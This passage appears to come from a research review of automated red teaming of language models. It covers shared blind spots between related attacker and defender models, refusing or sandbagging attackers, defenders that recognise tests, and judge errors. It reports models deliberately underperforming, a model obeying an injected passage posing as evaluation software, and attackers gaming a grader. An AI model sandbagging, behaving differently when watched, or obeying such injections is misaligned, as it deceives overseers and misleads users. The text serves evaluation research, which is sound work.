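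On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had reported large gains for GPT-5.6 after training it against GPT-Red. These figures suggest that the latest gains against OpenAI's own attacker may not carry over to other people's attacks. They don't show that the training failed, because they come from a competitor and GPT-5.5 had already been trained with earlier versions of GPT-Red.

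The reply therefore supports only a limited claim, that one model resists a particular set of attacks better than another. Those who make it concede that the rate doesn't measure the threat from real adversaries, and that it may fall while a danger the test doesn't cover grows. Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their objection to red teaming that aims only to find examples of failure, such as the cases where defenders mistook GPT-Red's text for their own reasoning.

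Gaikwad proposes separate measures of how efficiently an attacker searches a stated threat model and how quickly testers discover kinds of harm outside it. He expects automation to be the right tool for the first, but argues that the second needs people who know the places where the system will be used. He also recommends that every benchmark come with a list of the languages, jurisdictions and uses it leaves out. Such a list would help readers judge how much of the web is represented by the 129 browser scenarios in which Opus 5's results showed zero successful attacks.

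## Whether attacker and defender miss the same failures

A developer can list the languages and uses that a benchmark leaves out, but not the failures that nobody has thought of. The dispute over self-testing depends heavily on those failures, and in particular on whether the ones a model still has are the ones a related attacker is least likely to find. If they are, the attacker's results can keep improving while some serious failures remain. If they aren't, a related attacker is just a skilled and fairly cheap tester, and a developer can find more failures by running it for longer.

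GPT-Red's successes don't settle this, because we can't tell from them how many failures it missed.

### Why the misses might overlap

Training data is the most obvious link between the two models. A model learns little about situations that are rare in its data. If a defender has seen few conversations in Yoruba, its refusals may work poorly in that language. An attacker built from the same model may rarely write in Yoruba, or may write it badly.

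Attacker and defender may also reflect the same assumptions about what an attack looks like. Published jailbreaks and security research presumably shape what an attacker tries first, and developers use much of the same material to decide what to train a defender to resist. The defender has then had the most training against the attacks that the attacker tries first. An attack that nobody has written about is likely to be missing from both the attacker's attempts and the defender's training.

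Safety training could make the attacker and defender miss more of the same failures. Developers train a model on which requests count as harmful, and an attacker built from that model may classify requests the same way. If the training data never labelled some kind of help as dangerous, the defender will provide it and the attacker will be unlikely to ask for it. Using a helpful-only model as the attacker removes the trained refusals but does not fill any gaps in the data.

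These are reasons to expect an overlap, which could be anywhere from trivial to serious. Much depends on whether the attacker is unable to produce an attack or merely unlikely to try it, because more attempts or a reward for variety can help only in the second case.

### Calculating how many flaws escape

Software engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program. In this approach, called *N-version programming*, the system compares the programs' outputs, so that correct programs can outvote a faulty one. It works best when the programs fail on different inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) presents a theory of what happens when they fail on the same ones. Its central idea is that some inputs are harder than others for every team, so programs can fail together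 even if the teams never communicate.

The same reasoning applies to a developer who trains a model and a tester who attacks it. For each possible flaw, let b be the probability that the developer fails to remove it and t the probability that the tester fails to find it. If the two misses are independent for any given flaw, that flaw escapes both people with probability b × t. Averaging over all flaws gives:

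P(flaw escapes both) = E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The probability that the developer and the tester both miss a flaw is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of those rates across flaws. The covariance is positive if the flaws the developer tends to miss are also harder than average for the tester to find, and negative if they are easier than average.

Suppose the developer misses 50% of one kind of flaw and 10% of another, and the two kinds are equally common. The developer's average miss rate is then 30%. The table compares three testers with the same average.

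| Tester | Misses of the first kind | Misses of the second kind | Flaws that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak where the developer is weak | 50% | 10% | 13% |
| Equally good at both | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Weak where the developer is strong | 10% | 50% | 5% |

These testers would rank equally on average miss rate, even though the first lets through more than twice as many flaws as the third.

Eckhardt and Lee considered two programs from the same development process, so b equals t for every flaw, and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, credit Littlewood and Miller with the more general version, which allows the two processes to differ. The covariance can then be negative, so a well-chosen pair can do better than two programs that fail independently.

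A related attacker doesn't fit exactly into either case. It may share the defender's data and training, but finding an attack is a different task from resisting one, and a model could be good at the first and bad at the second. The formula shows that we need to measure the covariance, but not whether it is large.

### A hypothetical attacker with a blind spot

A hypothetical example can show why the covariance matters more as testing continues. Suppose a model has 100 flaws. On each run, a related attacker finds each of the 80 easy flaws with probability 0.9 and each of the 20 hard flaws with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.73. For comparison, suppose a second attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.73, and all runs are independent.

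| Runs | Flaws left by the related attacker | Flaws left by the even attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 19 | 7 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | almost none |

After one run, the number of flaws found does not distinguish the two attackers. After two runs, the product of the average miss rates predicts that 7 flaws will remain, which is correct for the even attacker. The related attacker leaves 12 more than predicted because both runs tend to miss the same hard flaws. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for two programs from one process, rather than two runs of one attacker.

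The related attacker's fourth run would find only about one new flaw. A developer might conclude that the model had almost no flaws left, although 17 remained before that run. Any estimate of undiscovered flaws based on the decline in new discoveries would be too low.

Suppose an outside attacker finds each hard flaw half the time. One run by this attacker would cut the 12 remaining flaws to 6. The related attacker would need about 14 more runs to do the same.

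The outsider can be useful even if it is a poor attacker overall. If it found only 30% of the easy flaws, it would miss 66 of the original 100 flaws in one run, compared with 27 for the related attacker. A developer who chose attackers by their average success would reject it, even though it is better at finding the flaws the related attacker misses.

These results assume that the related attacker has a 0.05 chance of finding each hard flaw in a run. If that chance were 30%, fewer than one of the 20 hard flaws would remain after ten runs, on average, and an outside attacker would have almost nothing to add. If the related attacker could never find them, all 20 would remain no matter how many times the developer ran it. The case for outside attackers therefore depends on how many flaws the related attacker is very unlikely to find.

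### Programs written separately still fail together

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of whether 27 separately written programs failed independently. According to Almeida and colleagues, it refuted the assumption that independence holds in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues attribute the common failures to shared interpretations of an ambiguous specification, common design strategies and similar reasoning by the programmers. Each of these causes has a plausible counterpart in red teaming. For instance, an unclear safety policy could lead a developer and a tester to overlook the same harm.

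But the amount of overlap can vary. Almeida and colleagues also cite later work by Cai and colleagues, in which better-trained programmers, stable specifications and a cleaner development process greatly reduced the number of shared failures. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that separate work doesn't guarantee independence, but not how much overlap to expect between two particular testers.

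Nogueira and colleagues repeated the exercise with language models as the programmers. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, discarded solutions that failed basic tests, and checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, for example, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. They measured, in standard deviations, how far the actual overlap exceeded the overlap expected by chance.

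On ordinary inputs, the average excess overlap was 2.04 standard deviations, and pairs from the same model overlapped only 0.36 more than pairs from different models. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39 and the gap to 0.78. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and much of the rise could be due to that, because this measure grows with the number of tests even if the underlying correlation stays the same.

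The calculation also treats all tests as equally difficult. A few hard tests would make programs fail together even if the models had nothing else in common. Shared failures affect someone who relies on the programs whatever their cause. For judging relatedness, however, the relevant figure is the smaller gap between pairs from the same model and pairs from different models.

Combining programs improved reliability more when they came from different models. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much reliability a majority vote among five programs would gain if the programs failed independently. Programs from the same model achieved 24% of that gain, compared with 44% for programs from different models.

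Changing the prompt made almost no difference to the overlap, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions. If attackers behave the same way, telling a related attacker to be creative will reduce the overlap less than switching to another model. But writing code to a precise specification leaves less room for creativity than writing attacks, so a prompt might have more effect in red teaming.

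### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second covered 71 models and 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

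After allowing for other characteristics, having the same developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 points on the second. On the second, if both models in an average pair became one standard deviation more accurate, the expected agreement rate would rise by about 13.5 points, roughly six times the effect of a shared developer. Two strong models from competing companies can therefore share more errors than a strong and a weak model from the same company.

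Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee much independence either. On the second leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related.

Later studies measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models from nine providers on a mixture of easier tests and on a harder test, MMLU-Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judged which of two answers was better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) had four Claude and two Qwen models forecast events, including 1,152 that took place after the models' training data ended. The table gives the average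 correlations.

| Test | Same provider | Different providers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging answers on RewardBench (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (Gemini) | 0.42 (leading models) |
| Forecasting later events (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) | 0.75 (Claude), 0.56 (Qwen) | 0.53 |

Sharing a provider made a clear difference among the Claude forecasters, but little or none in most of the other comparisons. The correlations between providers were already high.

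Suppose that two red-team attackers each miss 27% of flaws and that their misses correlate as the answers to Chen's mixed questions did. The chance that both miss a flaw is 0.27² + 0.27 × 0.73 × the correlation. Out of 100 flaws, two attackers from the same provider would both miss about 17.7, two from different providers about 16.3, and two whose misses were independent 7.3. Switching to another provider would therefore give only a small part of the reduction in shared misses that independence would.

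The judging experiment found a much larger drop when a leading proprietary model was paired with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The average correlation for these pairs was only 0.07. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* doesn't identify the cause, but the pattern fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models tend to share errors. The open-weight judges were also less accurate, and the paper notes that the most independent set of judges doesn't always give the best majority vote. This is less of a concern for a red team, because a weaker attacker's confirmed success counts even if every other attacker failed.

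The forecasting results are harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the correlation between Claude and Qwen models rose from 0.32 for events before the end of their training data to 0.53 for later ones. Forecasters who lack specific information may all fall back on how often similar events happen, and an unusual outcome then makes them all wrong together. The correlation could therefore rise even if models don't generally become more alike in unfamiliar situations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though these come from separate research.

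### Choosing a model that is really different

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared them using a file compressor. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately, because the compressor can reuse patterns from the first text to encode the second. They then adjusted the result to remove similarities that came only from using the same characters equally often.

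They tested the prediction on ten other sets of questions, using a score for how often two models gave the same wrong answer. A score of zero meant that the models shared wrong answers no more often than expected, after allowing for each model's error rate and for wrong answers that attract most models. The score was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no such relationship with shared errors.

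A developer could use this method to choose an outside attacker without access to its weights or training data, and it is a better basis for the choice than the company's name. However, even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than expected. Tieman and Markou also caution that their score combines failing on the same questions with preferring the same wrong answer, and only the first resembles a shared blind spot.

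Comparing models in pairs can also hide failures that every model shares. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all of them got the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted that all of them would miss only about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could account for some of those problems. But if attacks followed the same pattern, some failures would remain after a developer had tried attackers from every major provider.

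### The limits of this evidence

These studies all measured errors in code, answers, judgements or forecasts, and none measured missed attacks. A model gets a multiple-choice question wrong by picking the wrong option from a short list, whereas an attacker misses a flaw by failing to find the right input among an enormous number of possible ones. Two models could make the same mistakes in chemistry but try different tricks on a chatbot, or make different mistakes in chemistry but try the same tricks because they learned them from the same web pages.

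Some shared errors come from the format of the test. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared which questions different models got wrong and found that most of the pattern came from preferences for certain answer letters. After the researchers changed the order of the options, the remaining pattern was marginal and involved only a few models. They didn't test whether shared training data caused it. Letter preference can't explain the overlap in forecasts or code, but it is a good reason not to treat a correlation on multiple-choice questions as a measure of shared ignorance.

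The studies are most useful as a warning that an outside attacker's errors may be correlated with the defender's if both are language models. The evidence is stronger for a general overlap in errors between capable models than for a large additional overlap between models from the same developer. If so, using a related model as the attacker would have a real weakness, and using an outside model would only partly correct it.

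### Failures that self-play left in Go programs

Researchers have tested actual attacks in the board game Go. The strongest Go programs became superhuman by playing against themselves, so their opponent was as closely related as possible and always about as good as they were. Wang and colleagues (2022–23) trained adversaries against frozen copies of such programs, and the adversaries still won. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues found that new adversaries could also beat programs with later defences.

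Go programs that were superhuman on average still had weaknesses that self-play had not removed and that a dedicated opponent could exploit. They had these weaknesses even though Go is well suited to self-play, since the rules determine who won and both sides have every reason to look for a winning strategy.

The experiments don't show that the programs missed these weaknesses because attacker and defender were related. The adversaries had different weights and also a different task, since they trained to exploit one fixed opponent, while the original programs trained to play well against an opponent that kept learning. A copy of the original program might have found the same weaknesses if given the adversaries' task.

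There is evidence that language-model attackers narrow their range of attacks when they train against a fixed defender. But in Go, concentrating on a fixed opponent helped, because it exposed failures that ordinary self-play had left. A developer could reasonably use self-play to train the defender and then train a new attacker against a frozen copy of it.

### How being related could help

The similarity that may give attacker and defender the same blind spots is also an argument for using related attackers. An attacker that resembles the defender may be able to predict which instructions the defender will follow and how it will reason about them. The most suggestive example is GPT-Red's attack that imitates the defender's reasoning. However, Wallace and colleagues report that this style of attack works reliably against a wide range of models, so it may depend less on similarity between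 attacker and defender than it first appears.

An attacker with the same weights as the defender also has a model of it, so it may be able to predict a reply without sending the attack. This would be useful when queries are limited. The advantage should shrink with more trial runs, because an attacker with different weights can learn from the defender's actual replies. More runs do less to correct a blind spot, since the attacker still chooses what to try. If so, sharing weights should help most in short tests and become a greater problem in long ones. This reasoning needs testing before anyone relies on it, but it fits the hypothetical attacker above, whose runs were productive only early on.

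*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both sides. A human red-teamer persuaded several safety-trained models to help with jailbreaking. These models could then plan attacks, try them in conversation and learn from failures. The researchers point out that a model in this state can help defeat its own safeguards. An attacker can therefore be useful even when it is related to the defender.

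The best attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4o were models from other developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 93% of the harmful behaviours in HarmBench and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 91%. The researchers also used GPT-4o as an attacker, but it wasn't among the strongest. Any advantage GPT-4o might have had in attacking its own model was too small to outweigh the other models' skill or their willingness to attack. All the attackers worked from nine strategies written by people, so the experiment doesn't show which of them would have come up with new strategies on their own.

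The same paper gives more direct evidence that defenders from different developers share failures. The red-teamer developed the opening conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same conversation then worked unchanged on several other leading models, exposing a weakness in several companies' safety training.

### Separating relatedness from skill

A fair test of relatedness must account for each attacker's skill and each defender's robustness. The comparison by Kritz and colleagues doesn't, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides their relationship to the target. *Disentangling Intent from Role* used Qwen3-Max to attack both a Llama model and a Qwen model, but with only one attacker, a difference between the results could mean that one defender was weaker. GPT-Red's results against successive GPT-5 models showed that robustness varies a great deal even within one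 model line.

These comparisons therefore can't isolate the effect of relatedness. An experiment could do so by testing every attacker against every defender, using models from at least two developers. The following success rates are invented.

| Attacker | Against developer A's model | Against developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Built from A's model | 40% | 50% |
| Built from B's model | 20% | 36% |

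Looking only at the first row, relatedness seems to hurt, because A's attacker does worse against its own model. In the second row it seems to help. In fact, B's model is easier to attack and A's attacker is more skilled. If these effects simply add up, half the difference between the related pairs and the unrelated pairs gives the effect of relatedness:

½ × [(40 + 36) − (50 + 20)] = 3 percentage points

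Real experiments would need models from several developers and repeated runs, since a single pair of models could have unusual strengths that would look like relatedness in this calculation.

A success rate still wouldn't show whether attacker and defender share blind spots. Researchers would also have to record which failures each attacker found from a common set, assembled with help from people and many different models. They could then estimate how likely each attacker is to find each failure, and check whether attackers related to a model were unusually bad at finding the failures that remained in it. In the invented experiment above, the 3-point advantage could come entirely from finding easy failures more reliably, while the hard ones went unnoticed.

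## Whether the model attacks in earnest, notices the test and grades fairly

A record of the failures an attacker missed is informative only if the attacker was trying to find them, the defender behaved as it would in real use, and the judge could recognise a failure. Any of these conditions can break down in any automated test, but some of the problems are more likely when related models fill the roles.

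### Attackers that refuse

Developers train models not to help with harmful tasks, and writing an attack looks like one. The security firm Dreadnode ran into this problem with the agent it presents in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). A tester describes a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, runs the attacks and reports the results. In a demonstration, it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported attack success rate of 85%.

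In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the paper's authors, says that the agent sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because the model running it treats the goal as harmful. Models with strong safety training tend to refuse tests on topics such as self-harm and biological weapons. Dreadnode therefore used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both attacker and judge. This made refusals less likely, but the same model wrote the attacks and decided whether they had worked.

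If the test program counts an attacker's refusal as a failed attack, it understates how often attacks succeed. Suppose an attacker refuses 40 of 100 goals and succeeds on half of the other 60. The program reports a 30% success rate, although half of the real attacks succeeded. An attacker with safety training similar to the defender's will also tend to refuse the topics that their developer considers most dangerous, so those topics get the fewest real attacks.

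Kritz and colleagues, at Scale AI, found that even models they had persuaded to act as red-teamers sometimes later refused. This happened most often with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually while it was planning its first attack. The June 2024 version refused so often that it was a poor attacker, while the October version found jailbreaks for almost all of the 50 harmful behaviours in the same test. A developer who switched from the June version to the October one would see attack success rise sharply even if the defender had not changed.

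GPT-4o also did badly as an attacker, but it was willing to attack and wrote poor prompts. Kritz and colleagues had to read the logs to tell an unwilling attacker from an incapable one, because both can have low success rates.

### What helpful-only attackers solve

The usual remedy is a helpful-only attacker. A developer can keep a version of its model that never had refusal training, and outsiders can remove the refusals from models whose weights are public. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from 22 models by fine-tuning each on about 1,500 harmful examples.

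This makes the attacker willing, but it doesn't make it skilled or remove any shared blind spots. Outside researchers also can't do this with proprietary models. Panfilov and colleagues could include OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models only as defenders. Most independent tests of the strongest models therefore use weaker attackers.

### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues studied how much a weaker attacker matters by testing more than 600 pairs of attackers and defenders on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used four attack methods with up to 25 attempts per request, and measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam. Models that scored higher on the exam tended to succeed more often as attackers and, in most cases, to resist attacks better as defenders. Attacks succeeded far less often once the defender was more capable than the attacker.

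They describe the relationship with log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If A and T are the exam scores of the attacker and the defender, the gap between them is δ = logit(A) − logit(T). For a typical defender, the attack success rate S, counted as the share of requests for which any attempt works, follows:

logit(S) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The table applies the formula to that score and to a hypothetical score of 80%.

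| Attacker's exam score | Defender's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |

A good argument for using related models as attackers is that they can match the defender's capability. If a much weaker attacker finds nothing, the result may only reflect the difference in capability. A developer's best model may have no equal outside the company, apart from a few rivals' models that refuse to attack. A helpful-only copy of the defender starts out about as capable as the defender.

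But exam scores only roughly predict how well a model attacks or defends. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Training can also improve an attacker without making it more capable in general, as GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5 suggests.

More recent results show how much the formula leaves out. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used open-weight Qwen models without refusals to attack two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The revised edition adds Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. Across two attack methods, 2.7% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. The attacker used against Fable 5.1 was also newer, which could explain some of the rise. But a stronger attacker should have helped on every topic, and with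 the stronger of the two methods, success on child-safety requests fell by almost half.

Fable 5 appeared strong partly because it returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, the stronger attack method, a branching search called TAP, succeeded about 10% of the time against both models. An empty response is still safe, so the original figures are a fair measure of harmful output, but they are weaker evidence of how well Fable 5 resists an attack when it does reply.

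### Attackers that could hold back

A refusal is easy to spot in the logs, but an attacker could also pretend to try while writing attacks it expects to fail. Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Panfilov and colleagues mention it as a growing concern as automated attackers replace people, but they did not test for it.

Models can sandbag in other settings. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that language models can follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong, without being told to, after reading that a high score would lead its developer to remove some of its abilities.

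These experiments show that sandbagging is possible, but none of the red-teaming studies discussed here found an attacker doing it. We can use the results from Kritz and colleagues to check roughly whether attackers hold back when attacking their own model. The table gives the percentage of 200 harmful behaviours for which each attacker found a jailbreak.

| Attacker | Against Gemini 1.5 Pro | Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
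|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5 | 14.5 |

As an attacker, Gemini did 9.5 percentage points better than Claude against both Gemini and Claude. If each model had gone easy on itself, Gemini's lead would have been smaller against Gemini and larger against Claude. The paper's abstract and results table differ on which attacker reached 93% against GPT-4o and which reached 91%, but that does not affect this comparison. The evidence covers only two models from 2024 and would not reveal an attacker that held back equally against every defender.

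Reinforcement learning should also discourage sandbagging. GPT-Red earned a reward only when its attacks worked, so training would have weakened any habit of submitting bad ones. But training can strengthen only the attacks a model tries. An attacker that consistently avoided one type of attack would never earn a reward for it, and its overall success rate could still rise as it improved at other types.

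GPT-4o took part willingly, but its attacks were weak. Kritz and colleagues suspect that their instructions did not suit the model, which is the most likely explanation. But a sandbagging model would behave the same way, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4o was trying.

### Defenders that recognise a test

The defender can also distort the results by behaving better when it recognises a test. Staged scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausible company name or an inbox with little in it besides the one email that matters.

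Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

There is also evidence that recognising a test changes models' behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test than when they believed they were not.

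Anthropic has worked on the problem with two open-source tools. In Petri (2025), one model plays the user and simulates the software that the tested model is using, and another model scores the conversation. Bloom (2025) starts from a description of a behaviour, such as sabotage, and generates scenarios that might bring it out. Both resemble automated red teaming but look for a wider range of misbehaviour. They also rely on a model to invent the setting, and many of the clues that the scenario is a test come from that setting.

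In similar automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations, according to its 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. With Bloom, Anthropic elicited the target behaviour more often when it discarded unrealistic scenarios and those in which the model showed that it suspected a test. This filter cannot remove cases in which the model recognises the test but does not mention it.

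Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further work.

Most of this research concerns misbehaviour that a model might choose by itself. It is less clear how much recognising a test matters for jailbreaks and prompt injections, where the defender is supposed to be suspicious. Recognising a test can even make a defender less safe. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, an injected passage was written as if it came from the software running an evaluation. GPT-5.4 concluded that it should obey and repeated the passage's bad advice about account security to the user, while GPT-5.6 ignored the passage.

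If the attacker and defender come from the same line of models, the defender might recognise the attacker's text, which would give it another clue that it is being tested. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that GPT-4 could tell its own text from that of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. But when *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten newer models to identify the author of a text, only four ever named themselves, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. Neither experiment used attacks as the texts to be identified.

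However, a defender can learn an attacker's style without recognising that the attacker comes from its own line of models. For example, GPT-5.6 could have learned in training to treat the typical wording and layout of GPT-Red's attacks as signs of an attack.

### How judges go wrong

A *false positive* is a harmless reply that the judge counts as harmful, which makes the defender look less safe than it is. A *false negative* is a harmful reply that the judge counts as harmless, which makes the defender look safer than it is.

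Most of an attack's apparent successes can be false positives. In one of Franco's tests, PAIR made 4,346 attempts on Opus 4.8 while a fast scoring model graded the replies. A stricter panel of judges later confirmed only 333 of the apparent successes, or 15.5%. The scoring model must therefore have flagged about 2,150 attempts, so relying on it alone would have given an attack success rate of 49% instead of 7.7%.

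Many false positives come from replies that open by agreeing to help and then provide nothing useful. Conversely, when Franco read a sample of replies from Fable 5.1 that every judge had called harmful, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. In a typical case, the model declined to help with emotional manipulation and then listed the tactics as things to watch out for. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening will misjudge both kinds of reply.

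### Judges from the same line

If the judge belongs to the same model family as the defender, the two may have learned the same idea of what is harmless. Suppose the developer's training data treats a certain kind of unsafe advice about medicines as safe. The defender will give the advice and the judge will pass it. The measured success rate for these attacks would be zero, however often the attacker got the defender to give the advice.

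Models also tend to favour their own writing when they compare answers. Panickssery and colleagues found that this preference grew stronger as they trained models to recognise their own text. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou and colleagues adjusted for answer quality and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own output and to output from other models in their respective families.

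Some of the apparent favouritism is deserved, because a strong model's answers are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with checkable answers and found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually right. But stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias.

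These studies measured judgements of quality, so they don't show that a judge will overlook harm in a related model's replies. Results from Kritz and colleagues suggest that any such effect can be small. They used GPT-4o as a judge even when it was also the defender, and it still confirmed that most of the attacks had worked.

An attacker that judges its own attacks may instead overstate its success. Kritz and colleagues tried this in early runs and found from the transcripts that attackers often judged an attack successful when the reply only looked harmful, for example because it contained fictional instructions. They then added an outside judge, and another whose verdicts the attacker never saw. The test behind Dreadnode's 85% figure used the same model as attacker and judge, so the figure may be too high for the same reason.

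Self-grading doesn't always produce this error. In Franco's tree-search test of Fable 5.1, the attacker itself scored the replies, and the later panel confirmed 94% of those it had scored as successes. This was the highest rate the revised edition gives for any of Franco's tests. It could mean that the attacker scored accurately, or that it flagged only the most obvious successes and missed others.

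### Attacks that beat the grader

The judge sets the attacker's reward during training, so the attacker can gain as much from fooling the judge as from fooling the defender. In one of Wallace and colleagues' direct prompt injection tasks, the defender's instructions prohibited emojis, symbols and pictograms, and a program checked the reply for them. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The program counted Chinese characters as prohibited symbols, so a defender that replied in Chinese failed the check.

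A reasonable person would not call this a failure of the defender, since Chinese characters are ordinary text. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities. These attacks inflate the attack success rate and can also damage training, because the defender gets more reward for refusing to answer in Chinese. Using a judge unrelated to either model is not enough to prevent them, since the judge here was just a few lines of code.

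### Re-judging the apparent successes

In a June 2026 study, Franco tried to remove false positives by rechecking every apparent success. He put 7,826 harmful requests to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using four kinds of attack, for about 67,000 attempts on each model. A scoring model graded the replies during the attacks. Three judges from different developers (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5) then re-examined the replies it had flagged, and Franco counted an attack as successful if at least two agreed. They confirmed 1,620 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5.

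None of the judges came from Anthropic, so they had no direct tie to the defenders. But Franco later found that one of them had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged replies, so an attack needed only one more vote to count. If three judges each wrongly call a harmless reply harmful 10% of the time, independently, two or more of them will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If one of the three always votes yes, the error rate rises to 19%.

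Franco doesn't name the lenient judge. Qwen3.7 Max is an obvious candidate, because it had also scored the replies during the first round of tree-search attacks and would have been confirming its own verdicts.

The revised edition uses five newer judges from five companies and requires four to agree. The totals fell to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5. The table gives the percentage of attempts that count as successful under different rules, for the two attack methods that Franco tried on all three models.

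| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| At least 3 | 8.68 | 3.53 | 9.35 |
| At least 4 | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All 5 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, so that result is fairly secure. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 does worst depends on how many judges have to agree.

Much of the difference between the rules comes from one judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four called 58% to 67% harmful. Given these rates, Gemini could agree with each of the others on at most 54% to 62% of replies. It agreed on 53% to 59%, so it almost never called a reply harmful when another judge called it harmless. Gemini seems to have used a narrower definition of harm, and a vote among the judges can't show whose definition is right. Franco read small samples of the confirmed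 replies but did not have people check the results at scale.

Re-judging also cannot recover false negatives, because the panel receives only the replies that the first judge flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the first judge flags 60 of them along with 90 harmless ones. A perfect panel would reject the 90 and confirm the 60, giving an attack success rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%, because the other 40 harmful replies never reached it.

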